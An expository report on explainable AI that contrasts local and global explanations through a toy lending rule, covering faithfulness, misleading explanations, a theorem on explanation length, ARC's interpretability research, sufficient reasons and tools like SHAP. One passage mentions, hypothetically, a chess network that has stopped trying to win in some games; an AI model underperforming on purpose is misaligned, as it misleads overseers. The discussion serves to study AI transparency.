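# Explaining one decision or task of an AI system instead of the whole system

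## What does it mean to narrow the scope of an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. These systems usually contain a model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers training has fitted to data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. A language model takes in text and produces text. Either can be very large. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes models with millions of interdependent features, where a feature is one property of the input, such as an applicant's income. Explanations therefore often cover only part of what a system does, such as one decision, one answer or one kind of task.

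In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. An explainer gives it to an explainee, the person who asked for it or for whom it is intended. On their account, people ask because an outcome has surprised them, which means that something they believed about the system was mistaken or incomplete. The answer should show them what. Computer scientists often use "explanation" instead to mean a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Mittelstadt suggests treating these simpler models as tools for deriving explanatory statements, and this report follows that usage.

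The scope of an explanation is what it explains and the range of inputs and conditions over which it holds. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation covers the system's behaviour over all its inputs.

### A lender and two applicants

Suppose a lender looks at four yes-or-no facts about each applicant: no past default on a loan (N), a high income (I), a stable job (J) and a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot (G). Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender approves if and only if

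N and (I or (J and G)).

Applicant A has a clean record and a stable job but a low income and no guarantor (N=1, I=0, J=1, G=0). Applicant B has a past default, a low income, no stable job and no guarantor (N=0, I=0, J=0, G=0). The lender refuses both.

Four yes-or-no facts about each applicant give 16 possible combinations, and the lender approves five of them: the four with a clean record and a high income, and the one with a clean record, a low income, a stable job and a guarantor. The lender's rule is a global explanation because anyone who knows it can work out all 16 decisions.

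A local explanation of A's refusal can be shorter, and it can take several forms. Feature importance scores each input fact by its contribution to the output. A's low income and missing guarantor count towards refusal, while the clean record and stable job count against it. A sufficient reason (also called an abductive explanation) is a minimal set of input facts that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. A's refusal has exactly one, which is low income together with no guarantor. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, A would have got the loan with a high income or with a guarantor. A circuit is a small part of a neural network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who isolate it, produces a given behaviour. A language model can also generate an explanation of its own answer, either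 as reasoning written before the answer or as a justification written after it.

B's case is more complicated because any one of three things guarantees refusal: the past default, low income without a stable job, or low income without a guarantor. No single change would have got B the loan.

The difference between local and global also has a numerical version. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, score a set of features K, for one applicant x and a classifier f, by the probability

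$$\Pr_{z}\left[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_K=x_K\right].$$

The local score is how often the decision stays the same for another applicant z who has x's values for the features in K and random values for the rest. The global score is the average local score when x is also random.

If all 16 applicants are equally common, income alone scores 7/8 for A, because the lender refuses seven of the eight applicants with low incomes, but only 41/64, about 0.64, globally. Past default and income together score 3/4 for A and 29/32, about 0.91, globally. They therefore summarise the lender's behaviour better than income alone does, but account for A's refusal less well. A set of facts is a δ-sufficient reason if it fixes the output with probability at least δ when the other inputs vary. A's low income alone qualifies for any δ up to 7/8.

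A neural network has no such readable rule inside it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a small lending model to study how people read explanations. It was a three-layer network with six features and was right 73% of the time. Even a network that small decides applications using a collection of numerical weights, so an explainer has to feed it inputs and watch the outputs, or analyse the numbers. The lender's rule is artificial, but it allows every explanation to be checked against the truth.

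### Ways to narrow

The most obvious way to narrow an explanation is to narrow its target, the thing it explains. Mittelstadt describes targets ranging from the whole model to a segment of it, a group of outputs, or a single output. In the lender example, one could explain A's refusal, all refusals of people with clean records, or only the component "J and G". For a language model, the target might be a single task, such as adding two numbers. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations by intent. They call an explanation of a particular decision or group of decisions a "justification", and anything broader, such as an account of how two categories differ, "teaching".

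The range of inputs over which an explanation holds is a separate matter. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines it formally. Given an input x\* and a distance r, a local explanation at x\* is a simple model that approximates the complicated one well on every input within r of x\*. A global explanation is a simple model that approximates it well over the whole region where people intend to use the system.

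The lender example shows the role of r. The distance between two applicants is the number of facts on which they differ, and we can test the simple rule "approve if high income or guarantor" as an explanation of the decisions around A. The rule is right for all five applicants within distance 1, including A, but wrong for three of the 11 within distance 2. Over all 16 applicants it gets seven wrong, mostly by approving people with past defaults. The rule is the same each time, so we can't judge whether it is a good explanation without knowing its range. Mittelstadt describes the general problem as a trade-off between how much insight the approximation gives, how simple it is, and how large a domain it covers.

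Authors disagree about labels because the target and the range can vary separately. Asher and colleagues report that sufficient reasons are "known as global explanations", because the same facts guarantee the same output for every input that shares them. Koriche and Bounia count them as local. The sufficient reason for A's refusal holds for all four applicants with a low income and no guarantor, so its range extends beyond A. But it explains one output, so "local" is the better word for it under the definitions above.

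An explainer can also narrow an explanation by leaving out detail. Sheh and Monteath distinguish between explanations that identify the attributes behind a decision, explanations of how the model used those attributes, and explanations of how training produced a model that works that way. For A, the least detailed explanation is "income and guarantor." A fuller one adds that either would have tipped the decision, given the clean record and the stable job. An even fuller one would include the past loans from which the lender arrived at its rule. There is no natural limit to the detail one could add. One could print a computer's memory contents at every instruction, or all the weights and activations of a neural network. Sheh and Monteath grant that this is in a sense an explanation from inside the system, but it is useless to a human reader for all but the most trivial problems.

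The remaining choice is which question the explanation should answer. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for unifying XAI methods, lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change and a global pattern. In ordinary life, people often narrow an explanation by asking for a contrast. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Mittelstadt quotes, held that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a causal difference between them, so the explanation leaves out whatever the two cases have in common.

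Suppose A has a colleague with the same clean record, low income and stable job, but who also has a guarantor. The lender approved the colleague and refused A. The guarantor fully explains the difference, and income plays no part in it. If we instead compare A with a sister who was approved and differs from A only in having a high income, then income fully explains the difference. Both explanations are correct, and both explain the same refusal by the same rule.

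### Partial, inaccurate and misleading

Each of these ways of narrowing an explanation leaves out some of what determines the output, but the partial explanation can still be true. For example, the lender gives A a partial explanation by saying "your income was too low" without mentioning the guarantor. Saying "your job was not stable enough" would be inaccurate, because A's job is stable and had nothing to do with the refusal.

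Accuracy here means faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes or does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The remark about A's job is plausible because lenders do care about jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge might see a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

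They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, and give an invented example. A tool highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached any output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

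Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, so they call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The degree may differ between tasks and between regions of the input space, as with the rule of thumb that worked within distance 1 of A.

A true explanation can also mislead. Asher and colleagues describe a bank that correctly tells a woman she would have got her loan with an income of €100,000 instead of €50,000. It may be equally correct that she would have got it on her actual income had she been a man, and the bank chooses which explanation to give her. They call a prediction "overdetermined" when more than one minimal change to the input would reverse it, which gives the explainer room to hide a bias. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) also uses credit scoring to distinguish false explanations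 from selective ones. An explanation is unfaithful if it cites employment stability when the model does not use it, and "cherry-picked" if it lists changes to income, job tenure and loan size while the lender deliberately withholds that a change of gender would have been enough.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define a misleading explanation as one that leads a user to trust a model that does not deserve it, or to distrust one that does. They prove that an explanation can agree with the model on every input and still meet their formal criteria for potentially misleading a user. Their broader argument relies on correlation between features. If a model uses race, and race can be reconstructed from the other features, a set of rules that never mentions race can closely reproduce the model's decisions. They tested this on bail decisions with participants from law and criminal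 justice. Participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier when they saw an explanation of this kind than when they saw the classifier's own rules, which used race and gender.

The sanitised rules have a slightly different fault from the bank's statement, which is true of how its model works. The rules match their model's outputs but misdescribe how it produces them. Whether to call them faithful depends on whether "faithful" refers to the model's outputs or to its workings.

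An explanation can mislead even when it hides no prejudice. Suppose the lender tells B, "We refused you because you have a low income and no guarantor." This is true, and it is even one of B's sufficient reasons. The same explanation would have served A well. But when B finds a better-paid job and a guarantor and applies again, the lender refuses again because of the default.

### Sufficient and adequate

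In this report, a "sufficient" explanation is one that guarantees the output, as in the logical term "sufficient reason". An explanation that is good enough for a stated purpose, which everyday English might also call "sufficient", is called "adequate" here.

A sufficient reason for a decision may not show someone what to change. Low income with no guarantor is a sufficient reason to refuse both A and B, but finding a guarantor would get A the loan and would do nothing for B. Conversely, "with a guarantor you would have got the loan" is all A needs in order to act, but it doesn't give a sufficient reason for approval, because it also relies on A's clean record and stable job without mentioning them.

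An explanation is adequate only for some purpose, and usually for a particular person. Asher and colleagues set a demanding standard for explanations given to the person a decision affects. Such an explanation must correct whatever belief made the outcome surprising and expose any prejudicial factor that bears on the case. An engineer looking for a fault would need a different explanation, possibly with far more detail than any applicant could use. Mittelstadt reports a similar distinction from philosophy, between a correct explanation and a good one. A full causal account can be correct and still fail because the recipient cannot follow it. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a way to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, which is a standard of adequacy in the sense used here.

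## Why not explain the whole system?

B would have been better off with the lender's whole rule, which covers past defaults and fits on one line. With a rule that short, nobody has to choose what to leave out. The usual objection to explaining a whole system is that a complete explanation of a large model would be far too long to read.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an informal version of the argument. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could probably have built a model orders of magnitude smaller. The article quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough for software to recognise pedestrians, someone would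 have solved the problem ages ago.

File size is a poor measure of how much there is to explain, though. A network whose weights come from a random-number generator can also fill a terabyte, yet a short program and the generator's starting number are enough to reproduce it exactly. The argument therefore requires a measure that doesn't count data a short program can regenerate.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

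Suzuki and Wang (2026) give one reason not to explain the whole system in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They prove, using a mathematical proxy for each condition, that four conditions cannot all be true at once: the AI system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A string that repeats "01" a million times has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The conditional version, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that prints the output y when given the input x. If the task is to copy the input, C(y|x) is tiny however long the input is.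 An environment is complex if C(y|x) is large on average over the inputs that occur and their correct outputs.

Perplexity measures the system's performance. Given an input x, the system assigns each possible output y a probability Q(y|x), and the perplexity of the correct output is 1/Q(y|x). A system that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a log perplexity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Lower is better, and a system that is certain of the correct output has a log perplexity of zero.

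A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program, the "interpretation function", can compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. A short text may still be unreadable, but they argue that a sufficiently long one always is, which is enough for an impossibility proof. Without a limit on length, a model's source code and weights would count as a complete explanation. At 238 words a minute, someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, small by 2026 standards, would take about four years to read.

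The theorem connects these quantities in one inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[L|e_X|+2\log(L|e_X|+1)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[C(Y\mid X)\right]+c.$$

Here E is the average over inputs X and correct outputs Y, e_X is the explanation of the system's behaviour on input X, |e_X| is its length in characters, L is the maximum number of bits per character, and c is a constant independent of the system. In words, expected log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least the expected complexity of the correct outputs, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant. So if the outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

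### Why the inequality holds

The proof turns an explanation into a way of compressing outputs. Since the explanation is completely faithful, the interpretation function can use it to compute the probability of every output. These probabilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, with each segment's length equal to its output's probability. A number inside a segment identifies the output, and the longer the segment, the fewer digits that number needs. Suzuki and Wang use a standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, which needs at most −log Q(y|x) digits plus four.

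Someone with the explanation can rebuild the segments, look up the number and recover the output. The explanation, the number and a fixed decoding program together form a program that prints y from x. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest such program, so this one is at least that long. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the number begins, and the constant covers the decoding program and the interpretation function.

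As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose the correct answer to a typical question has a complexity of 10,000 bits, the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits, each character takes 7 bits, and we ignore the constant. A completely faithful explanation must supply about 7,970 bits, or roughly 1,140 characters. If the model improves and its log perplexity falls to 500 bits, the minimum rises to about 1,350 characters. A poor model with a log perplexity of 9,900 bits could be explained in about a dozen characters.

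### Testing the argument

The theorem covers explanations of the system's behaviour on a single input, so it still applies when the target is narrowed to one answer. But an explanation of 1,140 characters, the minimum, is short enough to read. The bound for a single answer can exceed the answer's length by at most a constant, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. For a yes-or-no decision, the bound is almost no constraint. "Refused" is a completely faithful explanation of the lender's behaviour towards A in this formal sense, since it fixes the probability of both outputs, but A learns nothing about the reasons from it. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can append the system's internal numbers to its output and apply the theorem to both. The theorem would then cover the inner workings, and even a one-word decision would become a long output.

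The argument has more force against global explanations. Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation must be at least as long as the longest local one, up to a constant. Their definitions also support a stronger result if we treat a million questions as one input and the million answers as one output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the answers have a combined complexity of 6 billion bits, even after a program has exploited every pattern they share, and that the model's log perplexity on them totals 2 billion bits. A single explanation covering them all would then need about 4 billion bits, which would take a year to read nonstop.

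The complexity premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the theorem implies that an explanation must be long only when the outputs are both complex and predictable. If the task is to produce the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses, the expected complexity is about 1,000 bits, but so is the log perplexity of the best possible model, and "all sequences are equally likely" explains that model completely. In Suzuki and Wang's example, the only correct output is a long string without any pattern. A model that has memorised the string has a log perplexity of zero, and a complete explanation of the model has to contain all the information in the string.

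Whether language resembles the patternless string or the coin tosses is an empirical question, and Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can realistically compute the answer. Instead, they point out that programs did not generate text well until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can. AI Frontiers draws much the same inference from the size of the weights. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't a proof, because engineers may have missed a short program that works.

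The bound's negative constant also matters, because it grows in size with the length of the interpretation function, which represents what the reader already knows. If that function contained the model's weights, the model's name would be a complete explanation. Readers know a great deal, and no one knows how many bits it would take to write that knowledge down. For a single answer, the constant could bring the bound to zero or below, so that it no longer limits how short an explanation can be.

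Shortness is an imperfect measure of interpretability because it does not account for how long the interpretation function takes to run. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data from people. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the whole network. That description is short and completely faithful, but nobody could use it to work out why AlphaZero made a particular move without retraining the network and studying the result. Suzuki and Wang list computing time among the things their theorem does not address.

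Complete faithfulness is a very strict requirement. An explanation that gets every probability right to within one per cent doesn't meet it, and neither does any explanation of A's refusal in the lender example that A could use. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate faithfulness to future work, but relaxing the requirement slightly would not help much. An explanation that assigns slightly wrong probabilities is a completely faithful explanation of a slightly different model, and the inequality applies to that model too. If that model predicts the correct outputs almost as well as the original, the explanation has nearly the same minimum length. A short explanation of a good model in a complex environment must therefore describe a model that predicts worse somewhere. According to AI Frontiers, the losses are likely to fall on edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the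 risks often lie.

The theorem sets no minimum length for an explanation that makes no claim about most outputs, such as "A would have got the loan with a guarantor", because such an explanation doesn't define an imitation of the lender. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem supports giving up on short, complete explanations of systems that meet its conditions, but it doesn't help decide which parts matter or show that any particular selection is adequate. The lender could even cite the theorem to defend the incomplete reason it gave B.

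### Explanations that only a machine can read

All of this assumes that a person will read the explanation. ARC, a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, does not make that assumption. It is among those who want to understand networks fully, rather than only as much as a given task needs.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* uses the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record and often predicts a smiling face. An explanation of this behaviour should distinguish cases where the model predicts that a person will be in front of the camera from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. But people don't need to be able to read the explanation. If researchers can define "explanation" formally and write a program that checks candidates, a computer can search for one.

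GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC hoped that an explanation of one of its behaviours, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", would need no more than 175 billion parameters. No person could understand an explanation of that size, but a computer might build it alongside the model, matching each small change in the model with an equal or smaller change in the explanation.

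ARC then gives a counterexample to its own hope. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a regularity in how the grid develops may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC therefore proposes limiting the computation used to search for an explanation instead of the explanation's size. A pattern can produce a noticeable regularity only if it often emerges by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. ARC presents this as a plausible conjecture.

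ARC wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it, instead of searching for it in the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could end up scrambled in this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case.

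### What ARC had achieved by 2026

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal the organisation adopted in 2025 of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, applies the idea to tiny networks, including a family whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining such a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights alone.

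The smallest network that the post analyses has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC derived that error rate by working through the network's behaviour case by case, and counted about 40 bits of luck in the derivation. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative, for example, counts as one bit because the sign could have gone either way. ARC regards a network as fully understood when the bits of luck don't exceed the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Complete explanations have a size limit here too, but it depends on the training process, not on how much a person can read.

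The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it seriously attempted has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 neurons compute. One approximately stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected for the same approach, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Analyzing the network case by case doesn't work either, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation of a much deeper network would contain far more bits than its weights.

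ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide layered networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network, without running it on any particular input. Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure that the estimate has to take into account, and the *Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, as opposed to inputs drawn from a known distribution.

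In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

In the discussion below the post, a reader asked what an explanation of a chess-playing network would look like. Christiano replied that it should predict how often the network wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the network had stopped trying to win in certain games, the predicted chance of winning would be lower in those games. But the explanation would not teach the rules of chess, and people could get answers from it only by asking precise questions. If the lender had an explanation like this, B could ask for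 the chance of approval with a better-paid job and a guarantor. The answer would be zero, and B would still have to think to ask about the default.

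## Which facts about the input are enough to fix the decision?

A lender that does not disclose its decision rule can still tell a refused applicant, "We would refuse anyone who shares these facts with you, whatever else is true of them." This claim is short enough to read, and anyone with access to the model can try to check it.

To state it precisely, let x be the applicant's facts, f the model and S a set of features. The facts in S are sufficient for the decision if every possible input z that agrees with x on S gets the same output:

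$$\text{for all } z:\quad z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x).$$

An applicant's complete file always guarantees the decision, so this condition alone isn't useful. A sufficient reason must also be minimal, meaning that removing any fact from it breaks the guarantee. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) traces the idea to 2018, when its inventors called it a "PI explanation", after the prime implicants of logic. The name "abductive explanation" followed a year later.

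### Releasing one fact at a time

The usual way to find a sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm. The explainer starts with every fact fixed at the applicant's value, then releases the facts one at a time so that they can take any value. After each release, a solver, which is a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, looks for a setting of the released facts that would change the output. If one exists, the explainer fixes the latest fact again and keeps it in the explanation. Otherwise, the fact stays free.

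For applicant A, who has a clean record, a low income, a stable job and no guarantor (N=1, I=0, J=1, G=0), the run goes like this:

| Fact released | Facts still fixed | Could the lender now approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | I=0, J=1, G=0 | No | N stays free |
| I | J=1, G=0 | Yes, with N=1 and I=1 | I=0 goes back in |
| J | I=0, G=0 | No | J stays free |
| G | I=0 | Yes, with N=1, J=1 and G=1 | G=0 goes back in |

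Low income and no guarantor remain. One pass is enough, because a fact that had to stay never becomes removable later. If some setting of the released facts already changes the output, that setting is still available after more facts are released.

With four yes-or-no facts, the solver could try all 16 combinations. Decision trees, which reach an output through a branching series of questions, are also easy to check. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) note in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that each check takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

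The deletion test is harder to run on neural networks. Many use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva showed how to write the test for such a network as a list of linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that records whether it is passing anything on. A solver looks for an input that satisfies them all, agrees with the fixed facts and gets a different output. In the worst case the solver has to consider every combination of yes-or-no values, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations.

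A calculation that takes less computation than the solver can sometimes settle the question first. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, 0.7 and 0.2, for which a tiny network produces a winning score of 1.4 and a rival score of 0.4. The method lets the second input vary between 0.2 and 0.5 and carries its extreme values through the network layer by layer. The winning score comes out between 1.1 and 1.7, and the rival between 0.4 and 1.0. Since 1.1 is more than 1.0, the second input can't change the decision, and the solver isn't needed. The ranges are wider than necessary (the winning score in fact stays at 1.4) because the method treats neurons that share an input as if they varied independently. When the ranges overlap, the solver still has to settle the question.

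### Three reasons for one refusal

Applicant A's refusal has only one sufficient reason, so the order in which the explainer releases the facts makes no difference. Applicant B's four facts are all 0, and B's refusal has three sufficient reasons: the past default alone, low income with no stable job, and low income with no guarantor. Deletion finds one of these three, depending on the order in which the facts are released.

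Suppose the explainer goes through the facts in the order N, I, J, G. It drops the past default first, because the other three facts guarantee refusal. It ends with "low income and no guarantor", the explanation that misled B before. The reverse order leaves only the past default. Of the 24 possible orders, 14 lead to the past default and five to each of the other two reasons.

All three reasons pass the same test, so the definition gives no grounds for preferring any of them. In practice, whoever runs the program chooses between them, and may do so without noticing, through the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. A lender that did notice could give B the reason that suited the lender best, and that reason would still be true.

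This freedom has one limit. If changing one fact alone would reverse the decision, every sufficient reason must include that fact. Darwiche and Ji describe Luna, an invented applicant to an academic programme. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and is not applying for the first time. The programme admits her, but it would have rejected her if she had come from a poorer town and nothing else had changed. Her other facts therefore can't guarantee admission, and all four sufficient reasons for the decision include the rich hometown. The converse holds for yes-or-no facts. If changing one fact alone would not reverse the decision, the remaining facts are sufficient without it, and at least one sufficient reason leaves it out. So a programme that gives a genuine sufficient reason can't hide a prejudice that decides a case by itself, but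 it can hide one when other facts would have produced the same result, as the lender can hide B's default.

An alternative is to give all the reasons together. Darwiche and Ji call a formula that contains every sufficient reason for a decision its "complete reason". B's would be a past default, or a low income combined with the lack of either a stable job or a guarantor. This would have helped B much more than any single reason. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the formula can stay compact, and for models in a suitable form a computer can find it in linear time.

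Researchers more often choose among reasons by length. A reason is subset-minimal if removing any of its facts would make it insufficient, and it is a smallest reason if no other sufficient reason has fewer facts. All of B's reasons are subset-minimal, but only the past default is smallest. Deletion guarantees a subset-minimal reason, but not a smallest one. The smallest reason isn't necessarily the most helpful. If B waits until the default is off the record and reapplies with nothing else changed, the lender will still refuse because of the low income.

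### Allowing exceptions

An exact guarantee covers every possible input, including ones that never occur. If low-income applicants never had a guarantor in practice, low income alone would fix the decision for all of them, but A's sufficient reason would still have to mention the guarantor. This strictness is one motive for δ-sufficient reasons, which only have to fix the output with probability at least δ.

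As before, if all 16 possible applicants are equally common, A's low income alone gives refusal with probability 7/8. The only low-income applicants approved are those with a clean record, a stable job and a guarantor. Now suppose that 90% of applicants have a clean record, 90% have a stable job and 60% have a guarantor, all independently. The probability of approval given a low income is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, and the probability of refusal falls to about 0.51.

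Both calculations use the same lender's rule and the same circumstances for A, but changing the assumed population turns "low income" from a fairly reliable explanation into one little better than chance. Arenas and colleagues count every possible completion of the fixed facts equally, as in the first calculation, and describe δ as a threshold that the recipient controls. But that control is of little use to a recipient who doesn't know which population the explainer assumed.

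Allowing exceptions also breaks the deletion algorithm, because adding a true fact to the explanation can lower the probability of the same decision. If all 16 applicants are equally common, the lender refuses 11 of them, or about 69%. It refuses only three of the eight with clean records, or about 38%, so citing only A's clean record gives a lower probability of refusal than citing no facts.

Deletion fails in an example from Arenas and colleagues. The model has three yes-or-no features and gives a positive output unless exactly two of them are 1. The input has all three at 1, so its output is positive. Releasing any one feature lowers the probability of a positive output from 1 to 1/2, but releasing all three lowers it only to 5/8. If δ is 5/8, deletion can't release any single feature, so it keeps all three, although the empty set would have been enough.

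### Narrowing the range of the guarantee

The guarantee can also stay exact but cover a smaller range of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) allows the facts outside the explanation to vary only within a set distance of the original input. In an image, each of the other pixels can become slightly lighter or darker, but a black pixel can't become white.

A small range can make an explanation misleadingly short. The distance between two applicants is the number of facts on which they differ. The lender refuses everyone within distance 1 of B, so no fact has to be fixed and B's sufficient reason is empty. Within distance 2, low income alone is sufficient, because if income stays low, approval would take changes to three other facts. B's original three reasons return only at distance 3. So a list may be short because few facts matter or because the explainer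 looked at a small neighbourhood.

The explainer could instead restrict the guarantee to part of the domain, such as applicants with low incomes. Within that group, the lack of a guarantor is enough to ensure A's refusal. Income matters as much as before, but it is now a condition for the explanation to hold instead of part of the explanation. An applicant who reads "no guarantor" without that condition would not learn that income mattered.

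### Anchors, LIME and SHAP

The most widely used explanation methods don't use solvers. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, searches for a rule that applies to the input and has high precision, meaning that a large share of the inputs satisfying the rule get the same output. Among the rules that are precise enough, it selects one with high coverage, the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. If all types of applicant are equally common, "low income" has a precision of 7/8 and a coverage of 1/2 as an explanation of A's refusal. "Low income and no guarantor" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. If the target precision is 0.95, only the longer rule qualifies.

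An anchor is therefore much like a δ-sufficient reason, but Anchors estimates its precision from samples. If one in a thousand matching inputs would get a different output, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Bassan and colleagues used a solver to check the sets of pixels that Anchors produced for images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The sets were sufficient for 25%, 3% and 17% of the images respectively, even though the guarantee only had to hold near each image. Those from SIS, another sampling-based method, were sufficient for 22%, 0% and 6%.

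This is a harsh test of Anchors, which only aims for high precision, because a single rare exception can make a set fail. Still, reading an anchor as "these pixels are enough" would usually be wrong on these images. Anchors is much faster, taking an average of 0.14 seconds for a traffic sign, while the solver-based method of Bassan and colleagues took almost three hours.

LIME and SHAP score features instead of selecting a set. LIME makes many variations of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to variations closer to the input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

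We can calculate Shapley values exactly for the lender. If every combination of the four facts is equally common, the probability of refusal is 11/16 before any fact is known and 1 once all four are known, so each applicant's values must add up to 5/16, or about 0.31. For A, they are 0.32 for the low income, 0.23 for the missing guarantor, −0.06 for the stable job and −0.18 for the clean record. For B, they are 0.15 for the past default, 0.11 for the low income, and 0.03 each for the missing job and guarantor.

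A's low income scores more than twice as high as B's past default, but only the default guarantees refusal on its own. The scores are correct, but each is an average over many situations, while a guarantee must hold in all of them. No cut-off on the scores can separate the facts that guarantee refusal from those that don't here, because any cut-off low enough to include B's default also includes A's low income. LIME's linear model may also fit the real model badly, even close to the input.

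### How hard the guarantees are to compute

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Many problems, including the NP-hard ones, have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Some kinds of reason are easy to compute for decision trees and others are hard, despite the trees' reputation for being easy to interpret. Deletion finds a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest reason is intractable unless P = NP. Arenas and colleagues showed that the same is true of smallest δ-sufficient reasons for every fixed δ. Their main result is that finding even a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason is intractable when δ is part of the input, so relaxing the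 guarantee to make it more useful also made it harder to compute.

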